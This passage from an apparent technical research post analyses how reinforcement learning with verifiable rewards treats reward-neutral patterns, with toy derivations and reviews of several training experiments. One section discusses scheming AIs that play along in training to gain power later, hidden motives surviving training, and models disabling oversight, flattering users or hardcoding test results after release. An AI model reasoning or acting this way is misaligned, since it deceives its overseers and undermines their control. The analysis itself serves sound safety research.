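
0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.042 without it

After one update, c₁ is higher than c₂. The gradient on the pattern's logit is no longer zero, and training starts to favour the pattern. As the pattern becomes more common, its branch gets an even larger share of the practice. Solving the equations numerically gives this path:

| Time | Outputs with the pattern | Success with it | Success without it | Overall accuracy |
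| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 84% | 74% | 39% | 68% |
| 20 | 89% | 90% | 47% | 85% |
| 30 | 92% | 94% | 53% | 91% |
| 100 | 97% | 99% | 70% | 98% |

The pattern doesn't help solve the problem. It becomes more common because the model got more practice solving problems in outputs that contained it. If the pattern had started at 20% instead of 80%, the model would have had more practice without it, and the pattern would have shrunk to 16% by time 10 and 8% by time 30.

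None of this happens if both branches share one success logit. Each update to that logit is 0.168 + 0.042 = 0.21. The two success rates stay equal, so the pattern stays at 80%.

Real models probably fall between these extremes. Solving an equation after "To solve this problem, we" takes almost the same skill as solving it after "Let's begin", so practice with one phrase should carry over to the other. Writing a program and reasoning in words have less in common, so the practice effect is more plausible there. Even then, it doesn't always decide the outcome. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code at the start of training, but its use of code eventually declined under true rewards.

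Chen and colleagues rule out the practice effect by assuming fixed success rates. Without that assumption, their simplified policy would show the effect at full strength. Each token's logits depend only on the token before it, so what the policy learns about answering after one pattern doesn't affect how it answers after another. The stable success rates they measured on countdown suggest the effect was weak there.

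If practice does make a difference, removing a pattern is an unreliable test of whether it was ever useful. At time 10 in the table, forcing the model to drop the pattern would cut its success rate from 74% to 39%, even though the pattern was useless when training began. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports in its abstract that cutting off a model's reasoning at a legibility threshold lowered accuracy by 53%, and suggests that the illegible text contributes to performance. That may be right, and the result is a good reason not to assume that odd-looking text is useless. But the same drop could occur if the model had learned to answer well only after such text.

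### What tips the balance

Because the reward exerts no pull on a neutral pattern, small additional terms can decide what happens to it. A KL penalty with coefficient β changes the gradient to

h(1 − h) × [c₁ − c₂ − β × (log-odds of h − log-odds of h₀)]

where h₀ is the base model's frequency and the log-odds of h are log(h/(1 − h)). (This assumes that both branches have otherwise moved equally far from the base model. If one has moved further, the penalty also counts against that one.) With equal success rates, the penalty pulls the pattern back to the frequency it had in the base model. If chance has raised it from 80% to 90%, a penalty with β = 0.04 pulls on it as strongly as a success rate 3 points lower would. With β = 0.001, the pull matches a difference of less than a tenth of a point.

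The same penalty can protect a pattern that does harm. Setting the gradient to zero gives the share at which a pattern that starts at 80% would settle:

| β | If the pattern lowers success by 1 point | If it lowers success by 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.02% | practically 0% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 3% |
| 0.04 | 76% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 71% |

A length penalty discourages a useless pattern just as a small drop in success rate would. If the penalty is 0.0001 of reward per token and the pattern takes 100 tokens, using it lowers the reward by 0.01, equivalent to a drop of one percentage point in success rate. A strict token limit can also penalise the pattern, but only when the extra text keeps the model from finishing its answer.

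Even then, removal can be very slow. Suppose the branches share their skill, there is no KL penalty, and the pattern lowers success by one percentage point. In the time it takes accuracy to rise from 30% to 99%, the pattern's share of outputs falls only from 80% to 77%. Bringing it down to 50% would take almost six times as long. A one-point difference is also hard to detect. With success rates near 50% and the pattern in 80% of outputs, it takes about 16,000 rollouts to reduce the standard error of the measured difference to one point. A harmful pattern may therefore survive only because training was too short or too noisy to remove it.

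### What this implies about hidden motives

Writers on AI safety ask a similar question about motives. If a model solves its training problems while pursuing an aim its developers never intended, it is unclear whether training would remove the reasoning behind that aim. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines "schemers", models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the probability of getting one at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation.

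In the two-branch model, the pattern could be a stretch of reasoning towards a hidden aim. If the language model solves problems equally well with or without this reasoning, rewarding correct answers won't remove it, which supports part of the concern. But the reward won't make the reasoning more common either, so equal success alone can't turn a rare motive into the usual one.

One argument for expecting schemers is based on counting. A wide range of long-term goals could lead a model to perform well in training to gain power later, while the alternatives require fairly specific goals, such as getting what training rewards. If training picked at random among all the models that get high reward, it would most likely pick a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts that training picks so evenly. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways to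 become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously but don't directly give a probability.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument altogether. They point out that much the same reasoning gives false predictions when applied to other questions in deep learning. Some defenders reply that the argument should count the algorithms a network could implement, not the input–output functions it could compute. Critics doubt that there is always a definite fact about which algorithm a network implements.

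The derivation counts against the strict version. With equal success, a pattern's share depends on how often the policy already produces it, not on how many variants it has. If a thousand different hidden aims together appear in 0.1% of outputs, they stay at 0.1%, and a single ordinary motive behind the other 99.9% stays there too. To get from the number of possible goals to a prediction, one would also have to show that the number reflects what the model does before reinforcement learning. (The comparison is loose, because Carlsmith counts the goals that different trained models might have, while h measures how often one model uses a pattern.)

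Carlsmith also uses a toy calculation to show how selection could overcome such numbers. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, then 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the imbalance. The two-branch model supports this only if the alternative earns more reward and training can act on the difference. At odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, the factor h(1 − h) is about 10⁻³⁰, so the plain gradient would hardly change the policy, and the policy would never sample the alternative. The natural gradient would shift the log-odds at a steady rate, as the toy calculation requires, but computing it exactly is unrealistic when the alternative never appears in the samples.

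### Small costs and goals that drift

It therefore matters whether hidden reasoning takes extra computation. Carlsmith argues that it does, because schemers must do things like decide to play along with training and check whether the time has come to act. As a rough example, he supposes that the first task alone takes ten of a model's 10,000 serial steps, or 0.1% of its computation. A schemer's goal could also be simpler and take fewer parameters to store, but he estimates the reduction at no more than one millionth of a large model's parameters. He therefore expects the extra computation to outweigh this benefit, though he adds that both effects could be too small to matter unless training optimises the model very hard.

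The derivation supports both of his points. Any net reduction in success makes c₁ smaller than c₂ and lowers the pattern's probability. But nobody has measured how much success a model loses by using 0.1% of its computation for something else. If it lost 0.1 percentage points, a pattern that started at 80% would still be at 79.7% when accuracy had risen from 30% to 99%. A model that sabotaged its work would lose much more reward, so training would act much more strongly against sabotage than against silent reasoning.

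Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training", and that training might then keep this conclusion but discard the goal the model had reasoned from. The two-branch model suggests that training would discard the goal only if keeping it lowered the reward. Otherwise, the goal would stay as common as it was.

He credits Katja Grace with a related objection, that the content of a schemer's goal could "float around" during training. A model that wants to make paperclips and a model that wants to make staples would both play along with training, so the choice between the two goals no longer affects reward. A model that expected its goal to drift would have less reason to play along in order to protect it. The zero gradient supports the premise that reward no longer holds the goal in place, but the goal will move only if something else moves it, such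 as noise, a preference for simpler goals or updates on unrelated tasks. A KL penalty could hold the goal in place as long as the goal affects the model's outputs.

Carlsmith also considers whether a model that cares about a task for its own sake would do it better than one that treats it as a means to something else. He compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one who loves the work and one who wants the money. The first might develop better instincts for it. He presents this as a speculative argument against schemers and gives it little weight. If skills are tied to motives, though, the advantage goes to whichever motive was present for most of the practice. That could be the hidden motive if it was common early in training.

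### Equal behaviour in training

Another approach starts with selection instead of counting. According to the post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, we can predict which "cognitive patterns" will drive a model's behaviour after release by asking which ones act during training in ways that get them selected. It describes three candidates. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after release, for its own sake. Schemers want that influence as a means to a long-term goal. Kludges combine many narrower motives that happen to work well on the training tasks, such as flattering the user or hardcoding expected test results.

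In the ideal case, all three behave identically during training, but they can act very differently after release, when the fitness-seeker looks for new ways to score well and the schemer tries to disable oversight. The post concludes that we need to distinguish between motives even when the behaviour looks the same, such as when a model cheats on a test.

The derivation supports this conclusion. If these motives produce the same behaviour on every training prompt, they have the same success rate, and the reward can't favour one over another. Their shares then depend on how common each was beforehand, which ones training has already removed, and any skills that developed alongside them. The tie lasts only as long as the training tasks stay the same. On a new kind of task, a fitness-seeker might find what earns reward sooner than a kludge tuned to the old tasks, and the gradient would then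 favour the fitness-seeker.

According to the post, selection of behaviour is not the only influence on a model's motives. A model may also change its aims by reflecting on them, and this could be the dominant influence. Its motives may continue to change after release, once models have better memory and communicate with one another.

The derivation also doesn't give the starting frequencies. It predicts that a neutral motive stays about as common as it was, which is reassuring if the base model almost never reasons that way and worrying if it often does. To find out which, researchers have to measure how often the pattern appears before reinforcement learning and track it through training.

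## Experiments that trace trained behaviour back to pretraining

To trace a pattern from the pretraining data through reinforcement learning, researchers need to know what the base model was trained on. The developers of Qwen2.5, the model family used in many of the results so far, have not published all of its pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining models from scratch on open datasets.

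The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Most of them learned from general mathematical text and code plus up to three sets of solved problems, each with a format that a program can recognise:

| Dataset | Solved problems | Format of the solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function that always has the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags |
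| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language with the answer in a box |

Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on GSM8K with right-or-wrong rewards. Most runs used PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older method that GRPO simplifies.

### One format takes over

A 150M model that had learned from all three datasets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within the first of ten passes over the problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. By the end, pass@64 had fallen slightly.

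The TinyGSM format gives a model this small a big advantage, because Python does the arithmetic. A TinyGSM solution is a program that contains no final number, so the grader has to run it to get one. A model that writes its solution in ordinary language has to do the arithmetic itself.

The TinyGSM format's advantage held even when another format was more common at the start. One 150M model was trained on one pass through TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. The TinyGSM format became dominant within the first pass of reinforcement learning.

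These starting shares also show that a pattern's frequency in the pretraining data is a poor guide to its prior probability. The pretraining data included 12.3 million solved problems from TinyGSM and 7.2 million from four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, yet the base model produced the OpenMathInstruct1 format more than twice as often as the TinyGSM format.

If each format's success rate stays fixed, the plain policy gradient can reverse such a lead without a large gap between the rates. Suppose the remaining 10% of answers always fail. The TinyGSM format then gains on its rival from the first update if its success rate is at least about 9% higher in relative terms, such as 33% against 30%. With a smaller gap, it would fall further behind before catching up.

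### When the wrong format wins

When Zhao and colleagues doubled OpenMathInstruct1 from four passes to eight, its format took over instead, even though the base model started with similar shares and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Accuracy dropped during the switch, and the model ended up worse than the one with four passes. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning.

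The larger models gave a third kind of result:

| Model and solved problems in pretraining | Format shares at the start | Most accurate format at the start | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150M, TinyGSM and 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 leads | TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150M, TinyGSM and 8 × OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 leads | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1B, all three datasets | Ordinary language is last | TinyGSM | Ordinary language |

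The theory with fixed success rates can't explain the second or third row. Under that theory, a common pattern can gain first, but the better one must eventually overtake it. An exact gradient also never lowers the average reward on the training problems. The format in the third row was rarer and less accurate than TinyGSM, so it should have kept falling further behind.

Changes in success rates during training most likely explain the third row. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 1B model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language, which gave that format more room to improve. Practice may also have helped OpenMathInstruct1 in the second row, because the model used that format more than twice as often as TinyGSM. But practice doesn't explain why accuracy fell, which suggests that the updates were unstable. Bad luck in a single run probably wasn't the cause, because the same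 format came to dominate when the same base model was trained with GRPO, and accuracy collapsed in that run too.

### What the algorithm and the penalty changed

With a KL coefficient of 0.001, PPO almost eliminated every format except the dominant one, and removing the penalty made little difference. With a stronger penalty of 0.01, the model trained on all three datasets still mostly used the TinyGSM format but wrote some answers in ordinary language. Its accuracy was about the same as with the smaller coefficient, and its pass@64 no longer fell.

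The same coefficient didn't have this effect under GRPO, where TinyGSM still became dominant. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the PPO code subtracted the penalty from the reward, while the GRPO code added it to the loss. That fits the finding by Shah and colleagues that adding the penalty to the loss gives a biased gradient.

Expert Iteration shifted the 150M models only modestly towards the TinyGSM format after three rounds. In each round, the latest model samples 64 answers per problem, and the trainer then trains the original base model, not the latest one, to imitate the distinct correct answers. So the paper's claim that reinforcement learning algorithms consistently converge on one format holds for PPO and GRPO, but not for Expert Iteration.

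Zhao and colleagues attribute the slower shift to restarting from the base model. Removing duplicates may also contribute, because an answer sampled twenty times then counts the same as one sampled once. This weakens the feedback that helps common outputs become even more common.

The variety came with lower accuracy. A model that reached 60% with PPO stayed below 45% with Expert Iteration. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar limit in a string-rewriting task, where fine-tuning on the model's own successful samples helped early, but the gains then levelled off.

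### A choice of quotation marks

The choice of quotation marks in *Echo Chamber* is closer to a neutral pattern than the choice of format. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a 150M model on TinyGSM alone. Each TinyGSM function opens with a docstring, a note for human readers that repeats the question. Python accepts single or double quotation marks around the docstring, and the choice doesn't affect what the program returns.

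Before reinforcement learning, the model used both kinds of marks. During training it came to use one kind almost exclusively, even though that choice should bring no reward. The result was similar under GRPO.

This seems to contradict the zero-gradient result, which predicts that a neutral pattern keeps its share on average. But the marks may not have been neutral for this model. If TinyGSM solutions with one kind of mark were cleaner, the model could have learned to write better programs after that mark, and training would then have favoured that mark. Random drift could also have caused the change, as could a bias from clipping like the one Shao and colleagues proposed for random rewards. Zhao and colleagues present the change as the model refining its TinyGSM style, and they give no separate success rates for the two kinds of marks. The result is a reason to doubt that neutral details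 always keep their share, but the cause of this change is unclear.

### Seeding behaviours that a model lacks

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when useful patterns are almost absent from the base model, rather than competing in it as in *Echo Chamber*. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with PPO on Countdown problems. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

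Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four behaviours that were more frequent in Qwen from the start. These were verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 examples written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeated the reinforcement learning:

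| Content of the examples | Llama's result after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- |
| No examples | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as real reasoning | About 30–35% |
| All four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
| All four behaviours, but only wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |

The last row is the most informative because Llama can't have learned correct solutions from examples that were all wrong. The gain must have come from how the examples approached the problem. The placeholder runs make it unlikely that longer answers alone caused the gain.

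In the model seeded with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning then made backtracking and verification more common, while subgoals and working backwards declined. But both of the declining behaviours persisted in models whose examples had combined just one of them with backtracking. So a behaviour could decline or persist depending on what else the model had learned to do.

Verification may have displaced the other two behaviours because it did the same job better. Alternatively, those two may have neither helped nor hurt much, and nothing displaced them in the smaller combinations. The experiments don't separate these explanations, because Gandhi and colleagues counted the behaviours but didn't measure how much each contributed to success.

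Qwen also stopped commenting on its attempts in words, a habit that had accompanied its improvement. Early on, it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, still checking its attempts but without the comments. Perhaps the comments had stopped helping and were using up part of the 1,024-token limit.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether pretraining data could supply the same behaviours. They searched a collection of mathematical web pages, where the behaviours were rare, and built two datasets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviours and one with very few. After further pretraining on the first dataset, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning and kept using the behaviours throughout. It improved little when the further pretraining used the second dataset instead.

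These results support the view that reinforcement learning needs an existing behaviour to amplify. They provide less evidence about patterns that persist through training without increasing reward, because backtracking and verification were clearly useful. The placeholder text could have been a test of a useless pattern, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't include it in the behaviours they counted.

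### How much of the distribution changes

A pattern could also survive because training barely changes the probabilities of the tokens that produce it. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took answers that trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B wrote to AIME 2024 problems and compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's at each position. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most log 2.

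More than 83% of positions showed almost no difference in the model trained with DAPO, as did over 98% in the SimpleRL model, which trained under tighter constraints. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed considerably more positions than DAPO did.

The few changes had a large effect on accuracy. Meng and colleagues let the base model write an answer but inserted the SimpleRL model's choice of token where the two disagreed strongly. Fewer than 40 such replacements per answer, less than 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's level. In the reverse test, inserting fewer than 30 of the base model's tokens lowered the trained model's accuracy to about 8%. At the positions that changed, training mostly moved probability between tokens that were already likely under the base model.

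The wording inside a fixed phrase or a formula probably survives because training doesn't touch it. But a habit can disappear even when almost no positions change. Suppose the base model often inserts a remark of 20 tokens and training makes it skip the remark. The trained model's answers then show only one changed position, where the remark would have started. The other 19 tokens never appear in those answers, so they are not compared.

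The measurement can also miss the loss of rare alternatives. Meng and colleagues usually compared distributions after applying a top-p cut-off. With a 95% cut-off, a token whose probability rises from 96% to 99.9% would count as unchanged because it is the only one kept in both cases, even though the combined probability of its alternatives would have fallen from 4% to 0.1%. They also ran checks with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions.

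The divergence was highest near the start of an answer, fell towards the middle and rose slightly at the end. Meng and colleagues associate the early changes with the choice of approach, and the late ones with the format of the answer and the decision to stop. Training is therefore more likely to change a stock opening phrase than a habit in the middle of a calculation, whether or not the phrase increases reward.

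The unchanged positions were mostly ones where the base model was already confident. This matters for the question of whether commonness itself protects a pattern. In the two-branch model, the gradient on a pattern is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the pattern's share. That factor is 0.25 at a share of 50% and 0.001 at 99.9%, so the same disadvantage acts about 250 times more slowly on the second pattern. A nearly universal habit can therefore outlast training even if it does some harm. (DAPO did override some confident predictions, so this protection isn't complete.)

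### Features that travel with success

Even a pattern that has no effect on reward can spread if it tends to occur in the outputs that earn it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology. If every output either has a trait or lacks it, and an update multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω, then

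change in the trait's share = Cov(ω, trait)

Suppose 80% of outputs have the trait. If an update multiplies the probability of each of them by 1.05 and that of every other output by 0.80, the covariance is 0.04, and the share with the trait rises to 84%. The equation is true by definition for any fixed trait, so it describes the change but doesn't explain why some outputs gained probability. Soubki and colleagues likewise call it an accounting mechanism and not a forecast.

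Soubki and colleagues first used it in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. The chance of reward depended only on each output's hidden quality, not on the trait, but they made the trait more or less common among the better outputs. With GRPO, the trait spread when it was more common among good outputs and declined when it was more common among bad ones. The policy could not keep a good output and drop its trait, so the trait became more or less common along with the outputs that had it.

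A language model can often separate the two, because it can write the same solution after a different opening. Their second experiment therefore used a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect on its answers.

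Soubki and colleagues treat following hints as an untargeted trait because the reward function never refers to it, but the trait still affects reward. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, so a model that struggles with arithmetic earns more reward by following it. In the experiment, training amplifies a useful shortcut that later does harm.

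The third experiment comes closest to testing neutral patterns in a language model. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, each active only some of the time. They picked 15 features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base. Before training, five correlated with correct answers on GSM8K, five correlated with wrong answers, and five had almost no correlation with reward.

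Over 20 GRPO updates, the first group generally rose and the second generally fell, with most of the movement in the first three to five steps. The uncorrelated features stayed close to their starting levels overall, as the zero-gradient result predicts, although some moved temporarily. The run was short, but the other features moved during it, so the lack of overall movement in the uncorrelated features is some evidence for the prediction.

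This evidence is still limited, because it covers only five features and a small KL penalty also helped limit how far the model changed. A feature can be uncorrelated with reward across all problems and still matter on some of them, just as a useless phrase can look helpful in pooled data. Soubki and colleagues didn't label the features or trace them to pretraining data, so nobody knows whether the features correspond to habits a reader would recognise.

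### Does the style of reasoning stay the same?

If neutral patterns keep their frequency, the style of a model's reasoning should change little where style doesn't affect success. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that the reward doesn't guarantee this. When a verifier checks only the final answer, the reasoning can drift arbitrarily far from human language while the expected reward stays the same or rises. The proof doesn't show that such drift actually happens.

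To test whether training makes the language of a model's reasoning strange, the researchers trained three small base models on GSM8K, with five random seeds each for DAPO and for supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They then gave other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them predict the final answer. If training had made the language strange, these predictions should have been less accurate.

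DAPO produced reasoning that was harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning did for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, even among checkpoints with similar accuracy, but the two methods barely differed for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two models had almost everything to learn. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, but hardly drifts when training only sharpens what the model could already do.

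Sullivan and Koller also had models from different seeds read each other's reasoning. The Llama and Gemma models trained with DAPO did worse at this than those trained on worked solutions. They take this as a sign that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, these changes can't all be amplification of what was most common in the base model, because every run started from the same one.

But supervised fine-tuning moved all five seeds towards the same clear, human-readable solutions. DAPO's reasoning may be harder to follow than these only because it kept the untidy style of a weak base model. To show drift, it would have to be harder to follow than the base model's own reasoning. The results for Llama and Gemma are therefore consistent with DAPO either changing the base model's style or preserving it.

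### Attitudes planted in pretraining

A few experiments plant unwanted behaviour, or its opposite, in the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their pretraining data contains so much text about badly behaved AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour noticeably more common, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

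Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, which similarly found that it was harder for later training to remove behaviour from pretraining than the reverse. But "post-training" can include imitation of example answers and training on human preferences, both of which may target such behaviour directly. These results therefore don't show what training that rewards only correct answers would do.

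A principle called RL's Razor gives a more general reason to expect persistence. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* summarises it as saying that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. Such a solution would leave a neutral pattern alone, because changing it would add divergence and gain nothing. However, the principle can only be a tendency. The policy closest to the base model would have kept some correct answers in every format, but in *Echo Chamber* PPO with the usual small penalty removed nearly all correct answers outside one format.

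No study described here isolates the effect of RLVR on a neutral pattern. That would require planting the pattern in pretraining, confirming that it doesn't affect reward, and measuring its share of outputs before and after RLVR. Zhao and colleagues controlled the pretraining data, but their formats affected accuracy. Soubki and colleagues chose features unrelated to reward but didn't control where those features came from.

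A small change to the experiments in *Echo Chamber* would fill the gap. Every TinyGSM function has the same name. A new version of the dataset could randomly give 80% of the functions one name and 20% another, so that the name carried no information about the problem or the quality of the solution. If only reward matters, both names should stay near their original shares. If being common is enough to make a pattern grow, the more common name should take over in almost every run. If the shares drift at random, the rarer name should take over in about one run in five, and the chance of the common name taking over in all of 20 runs would be only about 1%.

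## Training changes that keep rarer solutions alive

A model that loses a correct strategy may no longer be able to solve problems that require it, whereas losing one of two function names would do no harm. Researchers have therefore developed training changes that slow the fall in entropy, divide the credit for success differently among correct outputs, store earlier successes, or replace the objective or the optimiser.

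A single group of rollouts is enough to compare many of these changes. Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct, five using solution mode A and one using mode B. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Mode A therefore receives +2.89 in total and mode B only +0.58, and this imbalance can make the common solution even more likely relative to the rare one.

### Holding entropy up

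The simplest remedy adds an entropy bonus to the objective:

J = usual objective + η × H

The coefficient η sets its strength. The bonus rewards every kind of variety, including variety among wrong answers, so its value depends on the task. Gai and colleagues counted the correct solutions on four tasks and measured how the bonus changed pass@8:

| Task | Average correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
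| --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The bonus helped on tasks whose problems had many solutions, but the four tasks also differ in other ways, so the number of solutions may not be the reason. More entropy also doesn't guarantee more varied solutions. On mathematics problems, Lochab and colleagues measured what share of the equations in a correct answer appeared in no other correct answer to the same problem. That share averaged 0.182 with plain GRPO and 0.154 with an entropy bonus.

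Other methods restrict individual updates. DAPO raises only the upper clipping limit. Gai and colleagues adopted this change in their own mathematics runs, with limits of 25% upwards and 20% downwards, so a token at 0.02 can reach 0.025 instead of 0.024 before clipping removes the incentive. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two remedies by Cui and colleagues, give each token a score:

(log-probability − batch average) × (advantage − batch average)

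Clip-Cov leaves a few randomly chosen high-scoring tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the highest-scoring ones.

Trainers can also give successes less weight than failures. W-Reinforce multiplies the part of the objective that comes from successes by a factor λ, and EntroPIC adjusts the two weights during training to reach a chosen entropy. The failures-only run by Jin and colleagues is the extreme case. It had slightly better coverage than ordinary GRPO but slightly lower accuracy.

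Learning from failures still favours A over B. In a single softmax, penalising a wrong output raises the logit of every other output in proportion to its probability, so A's logit rises more than B's. Any gain in coverage must come from something else, such as more weight on hard prompts.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, make entropy follow a schedule, much as trainers schedule the learning rate. Their method, Entrocraft, discards rollouts with positive advantages when entropy is below a target range and rollouts with negative advantages when it is above. With entropy too low, it would train on only the two failures in the group of eight. They compared it with other remedies on Qwen3-4B-Base, averaging over three mathematics benchmarks:

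| Added to GRPO | Accuracy (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.0 | 71.9 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 47.4 | 75.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 48.2 | 71.7 |
| Entrocraft | 53.5 | 78.2 |

W-Reinforce and EntroPIC both reached 46.6% accuracy, with pass@32 scores of 73.6% and 75.3% respectively. Entrocraft produced a smaller gain when Li and colleagues added it to GSPO, a relative of GRPO, raising accuracy from 47.4% to 49.8%.

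In long training runs of 400,000 samples, GRPO stayed between 9.4% and 10.1% on AIME 2025, while Entrocraft climbed to 16.2%. Clip-Cov fell from 79.7% to 77.5% on MATH-500 during the last 100,000 samples. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to an uncontrolled rise in entropy, though Clip-Cov's AIME 2025 score improved over the same period.

Entrocraft also became unstable with a fixed entropy target of 0.5. As the model improves, failures become scarce, so the steps meant to raise entropy depend on very few samples. Steadily lowering the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 avoided the problem.

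### Dividing reward by frequency

IPS-GRPO, the method that Sinha and colleagues tested on their grid, changes how much each success earns:

scaled reward = reward / max(share of the group with the same outcome, ε)

The floor ε limits the reward for rare outcomes. In the group of eight, A's share is 5/8 and B's is 1/8, so each A rollout gets a reward of 1.6 and the B rollout gets 8. The total reward for each mode is now 8.

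But GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which is 16/8 = 2, and this leaves the A rollouts below average although they are correct. After division by the standard deviation, the total advantages are:

| Method | Mode A (5 rollouts) | Mode B (1 rollout) | Wrong (2 rollouts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reward | +2.89 | +0.58 | −3.46 |
| Inverse-frequency reward | −0.85 | +2.54 | −1.69 |

In general, if a group contains m correct modes and the floor has no effect, the mean scaled reward is m, so the update penalises any correct mode that makes up more than 1/m of the group. This evens out the correct modes' probabilities, but it can also make wrong outputs more likely. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, seven by A and one by B. Plain GRPO would make no update, but IPS-GRPO lowers the probability of A, and some of that probability can go to wrong outputs that the policy didn't sample.

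Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark on which each problem has a finite set of valid hypotheses. They measured the share of valid hypotheses that the trained model produced:

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the one for causal graphs depends heavily on the settings. With groups of eight and a floor of 0.1, recovery was 27.5%. That floor never takes effect, because an outcome's smallest possible share of the group is 0.125. Recovery rose to 42.0% when the floor was raised to 0.2, which caps the reward for a one-off outcome at 5 instead of 8. In the worked group, that cap would leave the A rollouts almost exactly at the average.

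Sinha and colleagues warn that large groups can make updates unstable, because very rare outcomes get very large rewards. But their results show no clear trend with group size. With a floor of 0.2, recovery was 43.9% for groups of 16, 25.6% for groups of 32 and 42.2% for groups of 64. The headline figure is the best of the 15 settings they tried.

The method also requires a way to tell modes apart. If outcomes are defined by the final answer and a mathematics problem has only one correct answer, every success gets the same multiplier. GRPO's standardisation then cancels the multiplier, and IPS-GRPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

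### Rewarding less probable successes

Lochab and colleagues avoid the need for mode labels by using the policy's own probabilities. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

J = log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

Z is the total probability of a correct output, q is the policy's distribution among correct outputs, and u is the uniform distribution over them. The coefficient τ sets the strength of the second term, which is zero only when all correct outputs are equally probable.

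In practice, UCPO keeps GRPO's total positive advantage for a group and divides it differently. With n correct rollouts, rollout i receives the share

w(i) = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/π(i)) / Σ (1/π(j))

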